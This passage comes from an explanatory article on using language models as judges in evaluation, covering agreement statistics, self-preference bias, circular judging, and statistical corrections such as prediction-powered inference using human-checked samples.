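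The judge may not have had the reference answers. Farinas and colleagues say they gave it the policy text that the assistant had retrieved and three marked examples, but they don't mention the references. The judge came closer to people on a second criterion, whether the policy text supported the reply. Its average score was 1.67 and theirs was 1.63, with a kappa of 0.40. The judge may be better at comparing two texts than at deciding what is true, but one small test is weak evidence for that.

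The judge's leniency also varied with the quality of the answers. The assistant ran on a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. When the team switched to the full version and made some other changes to the software, the average human score for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43. The judge recorded a much smaller improvement because it inflated the worse version's scores more. A constant bias would have left the difference between the versions intact. On the better answers, the judge's kappa with people rose to 0.463.

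The 88.3% and the 0.144 are not on the same scale, because the first is raw agreement and the second is corrected for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges from nine providers and warn that raw agreement systematically overstates how well a judge tells good answers from bad. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

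(*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If people and the judge each accept half the answers, chance alone gives 50% agreement, so observed agreement of 88.3% gives a kappa of 0.77. If each accepts 90% of the answers, chance gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and the same 88.3% gives a kappa of only 0.35. In that second case, a useless judge that accepted every answer would still agree with people 90% of the time.

Kappa can mislead too. With human references, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.81 on the finance and MT-Bench questions that it had missed, but only 0.59 on those that it had answered correctly. On F1, which doesn't correct for chance, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.86. The gap in kappa probably arises because easier questions have few wrong answers, so a handful of marking errors lowers kappa sharply. It is clearer to report separately the share of right answers that the judge rejects and the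 share of wrong answers that it accepts. An evaluator also needs both rates to correct a score from a human-checked sample.

People sometimes disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *LEXam* (2025), a test built from 340 law exams, three legal experts marked the same answers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. This can happen when markers rank the answers similarly but some give higher marks than others. A judge whose kappa with one of these experts was 0.49 would match that expert as well as another expert would.

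The published labels for *No Free Labels* include similar splits. One GPT-4o response explains how to calculate the standard deviation of a portfolio of two shares. One person marked it incorrect and two were not sure, although all three had the reference answer. Short factual answers leave much less room for disagreement.

Models may be poor at marking essay-style legal work, even when the human markers are experienced. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. A model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. For reliable marking, evaluators should therefore choose questions with short answers where possible, or split a long reference answer into separate points for the model to check one at a time.

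### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give its own answers better marks than they deserve. To detect it, an evaluator needs to know how good the answers are, because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

People had already marked every response, so Krumdick and colleagues could count how often each judge accepted its own wrong answers and how often it accepted those of other models. On average, the judges accepted more of their own wrong answers, whatever kind of reference they had. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. Human references narrowed the gap and reduced both kinds of error.

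Part of this effect can arise without favouritism. If a model has wrongly learned that a lease expense is $10,500, it will give that figure when answering and accept it when marking. It would accept the same figure from any other model, but its own answers are the most likely to contain its mistakes. A correct reference answer removes most of this problem. The rest of the effect may come from a preference for familiar wording or reasoning, which a reference does less to change. *LEXam* cites earlier findings that judges can also favour other models from the same company, so using a company's older model to mark its newer one does not reliably avoid the problem.

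Self-preference is also a concern when a model writes the references and people check them. These references worked nearly as well as human-written ones in the overall comparison, but Krumdick and colleagues warn that they may increase self-preference. A reference in the judge's own style could make the judge's answers look like a closer match than another candidate's equally correct answers. For short answers, writing the reference as a bare fact, such as "$7,875", and keeping the working separate should reduce the risk.

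Even a careful check for self-preference can be inconclusive. Farinas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark seven models, including itself. It gave itself the highest average score, 1.833 out of 2, and Llama 3.3 70B the second highest, 1.766. Two judges that were not among the seven, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, marked the same answers and also put GPT-5.4 first, which makes gross favouritism unlikely. But GPT-5.4's lead of 0.067 in its own marking was smaller than the variation in scores between runs, about 0.08, so the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out a small bias. With only 43 questions, a bias large enough to decide first place could go unnoticed.

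The simplest precaution is to use a judge that is unrelated to any of the candidates. When the candidates come from every major company, an evaluator can instead use two judges from different companies and have people mark the answers on which the judges disagree. This doesn't catch mistakes that both judges make, but a correct reference answer makes such mistakes less likely.

### What if a system contains its own judge?

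In document search, a judge usually has no reference answer to compare with. It reads a query and a document and decides whether the document is relevant, and its decision becomes the answer key. Georgian AI Lab's *Evaluating Retrieval Without Ground Truth* recommends this approach because it avoids the cost of human labels. The evaluator describes what counts as relevant, and the model applies that description.

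Many search systems now use a language model as their last step, to sort the results by relevance. If the same model then judges those results, the test measures whether the model agrees with itself. Suppose people consider documents A, B, C, D and E relevant to a query, while the model chooses A, B, C, X and Y. One system uses the model to sort its results and returns the model's five choices. Another system doesn't use the model, and returns A, B, C, D and an irrelevant document, Z.

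| System | Relevant according to people | Relevant according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts its results with the judge's model | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Does not use the model | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

People prefer the second system, but the judge gives the first a perfect score. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues found the same score inflation in real systems.

Georgian AI Lab concedes that Soboroff's ceiling is an important concern when an evaluator treats the model's labels as absolute truth. Approximate labels may be good enough for a developer comparing two versions of one system, but only if the judge is no more closely related to one version than to the other. If the newer version adds the judge's model as a sorting step, its score will rise whether or not its results have improved.

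The same circularity can arise in question answering. A system may draft ten answers, use a model to choose the best and return that one. If that model later marks the system without a reference, it is approving its own choice. A human-written reference largely avoids this problem, because the answer has to match something the model didn't choose. In search, documents that people have judged serve the same purpose. Search research has relied for decades on human judgments of relevance because automatic measures of word overlap were much worse, according to *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing judges of systems that answer with citations.

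Evaluators often defend model judges by showing that the models rank systems in nearly the same order as people do. The search researchers Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz have pointed out that this is weak evidence, using a comparison of 75 search systems in which the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Even at that level, most of the agreement can come from easy decisions, such as putting a good system above a terrible one.

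Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in opposite orders. Seventy-five systems make 2,775 pairs, so a correlation of 0.89 means that the rankings disagree on 5.5% of the pairs, or about 153. The best 18 systems make 153 pairs among themselves. The judge could therefore reverse the order of those 18, putting the best system in 18th place, and still reach 0.89 if it ranked everything else correctly.

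Real errors are unlikely to be that concentrated, but they are probably more common near the top. The best systems are often close together, so a small bias can change their order, and they are also the most likely to contain a strong language model similar to the judge. The first problem appears on a small scale in Farinas and colleagues' test of seven models. GPT-5.4's ranking of the other six correlated at 0.94 and 0.89 with those of the two outside judges, yet one of those judges put Claude Opus 4.5 above Llama 3.3 70B and the other put it below. An evaluator who wants to know which system is best should recalculate the agreement for the leading systems alone and have people mark the answers or documents on which those systems differ.

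## How many answers must people check when a model marks the rest?

Suppose a judge passes 82% of a candidate's answers, but people would pass only 75% of them. Having the judge mark more answers reduces the random error but not this seven-point bias, so the error bars narrow around 82% instead of 75%.

| Answers the judge marks | 95% interval around 82% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% to 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 79.6% to 84.4% |
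| 10,000 | 81.2% to 82.8% |

The interval includes 75% with 100 answers but not with 1,000. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They had two judges predict which of two chatbots' replies people had preferred, for three pairs of chatbots. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the 90% interval from the raw judge marks missed the true result in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

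A model judge that agrees closely with people can still lead to false findings. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

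### Correcting the score with a human-checked sample

People can mark a random sample of the answers to measure the judge model's bias. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, corrects for that bias by taking the judge's average mark over all the answers and adding the average difference (human mark minus judge mark) on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers, and people check 400 of them.

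| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 286 | 10 | 296 (74%) |
| People fail | 38 | 66 | 104 |
| Total | 324 (81%) | 76 | 400 |

The estimate is 82% + (74% − 81%) = 75%.

Its uncertainty comes mainly from the 400 differences. The difference is −1 for the 38 answers that the judge wrongly passed (9.5%), +1 for the ten that it wrongly failed (2.5%), and 0 for the rest. The variance of these differences is 0.12 − 0.07² = 0.115, so the standard error is

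√(0.115/400 + 0.82 × 0.18/10,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

The 400 human marks alone would give 74% with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/400), or about 2.2 points. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of marks, so adding the judge's marks reduces the error as much as having about 1.6 times as many human marks would, or 640 instead of 400.

A poor judge can make this estimate worse than the human marks alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight:

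human average on the sample + weight × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's marks. The best weight in the example is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 74.7% and makes each human mark worth almost 1.8 human marks. The number of answers people must check then depends on the margin of error the evaluator will accept.

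| 95% margin of error | Human marks alone | Human marks with this judge's help |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 300 | 165 |
| ± 3 points | 820 | 470 |
| ± 2 points | 1,850 | 1,100 |

People must check more answers to compare two candidates than to score one. If each candidate's score has a margin of error of three points and people check a separate sample for each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 points. It is usually smaller if people check both candidates' answers to the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

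Arawjo's software does not report any result based on fewer than 15 human marks, but 15 is still far too few to tell good models apart.

The correction treats the human marks as right, although people make mistakes too. If they mark against a wrong reference answer, the corrected score will also contain that error.

### Why the sample must be random

Having people check the doubtful answers, such as those on which two judges disagree, works well for finding mistakes, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

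If people check only answers that the judge failed, then in the example they would pass 10 out of every 76, or 13%, while the judge passes none. The correction would add 13 points and raise the estimate to 95%. If people check only answers that the judge passed, they would pass 88% of them, and the correction would lower the estimate to 70%. Checking more answers of the same kind would not fix either estimate.

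An evaluator can check passes and failures at different rates, as long as the answers checked in each group are chosen at random and each group's result is weighted by its share of all answers. Here, the weighted average is 0.82 × 88.3% + 0.18 × 13.2% ≈ 75%.

People checking the answers should not see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it and makes the judge look better than it is. An evaluator who uses human marks to improve the judge's instructions also needs a fresh sample afterwards, because the judge will probably do better on the answers that shaped those instructions than on new ones.

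### Why a judge rarely halves the work

The judge's marks help only to the extent that they rise and fall with the human marks. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets, then even with unlimited judge marks, each human mark is worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

marks. In the worked example *ρ*² is 0.45, so the limit is about 1.8. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no other unbiased correction of pass-or-fail marks can do better, unless it also uses information about the individual questions.

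Their main result, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference under the subtitle "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", is that no such correction can cut the human marks needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate. The result applies when the judge agrees with correct marks on at least half the answers, but on no larger a share than the candidate's own score. Under that condition *ρ*² is at most one half, so each human mark is worth at most two.

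Suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten marking errors. If the judge passes four of the ten wrong answers, its other six errors are right answers that it failed. It also failed the remaining six wrong answers, so half of the 12 answers it failed were right. This proportion is the same unless the judge passes all ten wrong answers.

| Wrong answers caught | Right answers failed | Agreement with people | Most that each human mark can be worth |
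|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 1 |

In the last row the judge passes everything and saves people no work at all.

For the general case, let *f* be the share of answers that people fail, *g* the share that the judge fails, and *c* the share that both fail. Then

*ρ*² = (*c* − *fg*)² / (*f*(1 − *f*)*g*(1 − *g*)).

The share *c* can't exceed *f*. It also can't exceed *g*/2, because at least half of the answers the judge fails are false alarms. So *c* − *fg* is at most *f*(1 − *g*) and at most *g*(½ − *f*). If the judge's marks are positively correlated with people's, multiplying the two limits gives *ρ*² ≤ (½ − *f*)/(1 − *f*), which is at most one half.

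The worked example doesn't meet the condition, because the judge agrees with people on 88% of answers and the candidate scores only 74%. The limit on the saving is still below a factor of two, and Dorner and colleagues found the same in most of their experiments. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. They also cite a 2018 study in which older automatic measures saved only about 10%, and later work in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

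The MMLU judges had no reference answers, so each used its own answers as the key, and marking was no easier than taking the exam. Marking is usually much easier with an independent reference answer, and the limit may not apply. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked 99.4% of answers correctly. If a judge that accurate split its errors evenly between passing wrong answers and failing right ones, and the candidate scored 74%, each human mark could be worth about 30 human marks without the judge, given enough judge marks. A sample of 400 would contain only two or three marking errors, too few to measure either kind well, but it would be enough to show that errors are rare.

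Good references therefore reduce the amount of human marking needed and make the score more accurate. The reduction shrinks again as candidates improve, because the limit of two applies again once a candidate scores 99.4% or more.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Another approach uses two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge passes, which is 286 of 296 in the example, or 96.6%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, 38 of 104, or 36.5%. The judge's overall pass rate is a mixture of the two, so an evaluator can work back to the candidate's accuracy:

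accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = (0.82 − 0.365) / (0.966 − 0.365) ≈ 75.7%.

This estimate is close to the earlier one, but its standard error is about 2.4 points, larger than the 2.2 from ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples this method is never more precise than prediction-powered inference, and is equally precise only when the judge is perfect. The formula divides by the gap between the two rates, so it magnifies errors when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. It is also unreliable when either rate is estimated from very few answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one rate came from three labels, and three of the four corrected scores fell below zero.

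Shen, Balashankar and colleagues reduce this instability in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) by keeping both rates within bounds. They use the human-checked sample to work out a plausible range for each rate. For the 400 answers above, the ranges would be roughly 95% to 97.5% for the true-positive rate and 31% to 42% for the false-positive rate. They then look for the accuracy and the pair of rates within those ranges that best fit all the human and judge marks together.

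On tests of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate rates for each group, lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when people had marked few answers. However, the bounds may be wrong. Shen and colleagues show that if an evaluator fixes the rates at the wrong values, the estimate stays biased no matter how many answers people and the judge mark.

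Error rates are attractive because an evaluator might measure them once and reuse them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rates still give an unbiased score on a test with a different share of right answers, whereas prediction-powered inference with the old sample would not. The score is unbiased only if the judge's verdict depends on whether an answer is correct, and not on who wrote it or how it is written.

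Candidates often differ in the share of their wrong answers that the judge passes. Suppose a second candidate is also about 75% accurate but writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge passes 50% of them instead of 36.5%. Its raw pass rate is 85%. Correcting that rate with the first candidate's rates gives about 81%, so the second candidate seems to lead by five points although the two are equally accurate.

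In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger distortion in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges saw the models' reasoning but not their final answers or a reference answer. One of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

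| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge marks | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Qwen's error rates, used for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates for each candidate | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with a sample for each candidate | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Sharing error rates between the candidates made the raw result much worse, and the true value fell well outside the 95% intervals. Using separate rates avoided a confident mistake, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Only PPI++ ranked the candidates correctly, though it overstated the lead. An unlucky sample was probably part of the reason, since PPI++ has almost no systematic bias when the checked answers are chosen at random.

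One possible safeguard is to compare the gap between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each candidate, but a similar gap is not enough to justify using the same rates for both, because small differences in the rates matter when the candidates are close. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in that gap with either judge. Yet using the same rates for both candidates turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 points with Gemma 4 31B. With Mistral Large, the true-positive rates alone did clearly differ, at 89% for Gemma and 95% for Qwen.

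Researchers sometimes assume that a model's error rates on the answers people checked also apply to other kinds of answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. People had checked 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The study applied the error rates from those 164 pairs to human-human pairs as well, and called this "plausible but untested". Having people check a few dozen human-human pairs would have tested the assumption.

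The safest plan is to check a separate random sample of answers from each candidate. If 20 candidates each answered 4,000 questions and people checked 400 answers from each, they would mark 8,000 of the 80,000 answers, or a tenth.

### What to report: the example of Peerify

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports most of what readers need to judge its automatic labels. Its test has 800 claims made by peer reviewers about research papers, each labelled "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not determined". Two people separately labelled 300 of the claims by hand, agreeing with a kappa of about 0.96, and resolved their differences by discussion. The automatic labels matched their final labels on 271 claims, or 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.87. With 300 claims, sampling error alone means the true agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 93%.

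Based on 90.3% agreement alone, the share of supported claims could be almost ten points too high or too low. But the paper also includes the full table comparing human and automatic labels. People labeled 77 of the 300 claims as supported (25.7%), and the automatic method labeled 69 as supported (23.0%). Only three claims were labeled supported by one and not supported by the other. In the full set, the automatic method labeled 27.1% of claims as supported. If the 300 are a random sample of the 800, the corrected share is 27.1 + (25.7 − 23.0) = 29.8%.

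The labelling was only partly automatic. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first labelled every claim, and a person settled the 40% on which they disagreed. The 90.3% therefore measures the models with substantial human help, and either model alone might do worse.

The paper is also inconsistent about which labels it compared. It has two sets, one based on the discussion between authors and reviewers and the other on the manuscript alone. The text above the table names the manuscript set, but the table lists 13% of claims as "not determined", which is close to the 10.5% in the discussion set and far from the 45% in the manuscript set. The ethics statement also gives 150 hand-labelled claims, not 300. Anyone who wants to use the table to correct a score has to know which labels it describes, because the bias of one set can't be inferred from the bias of the other.
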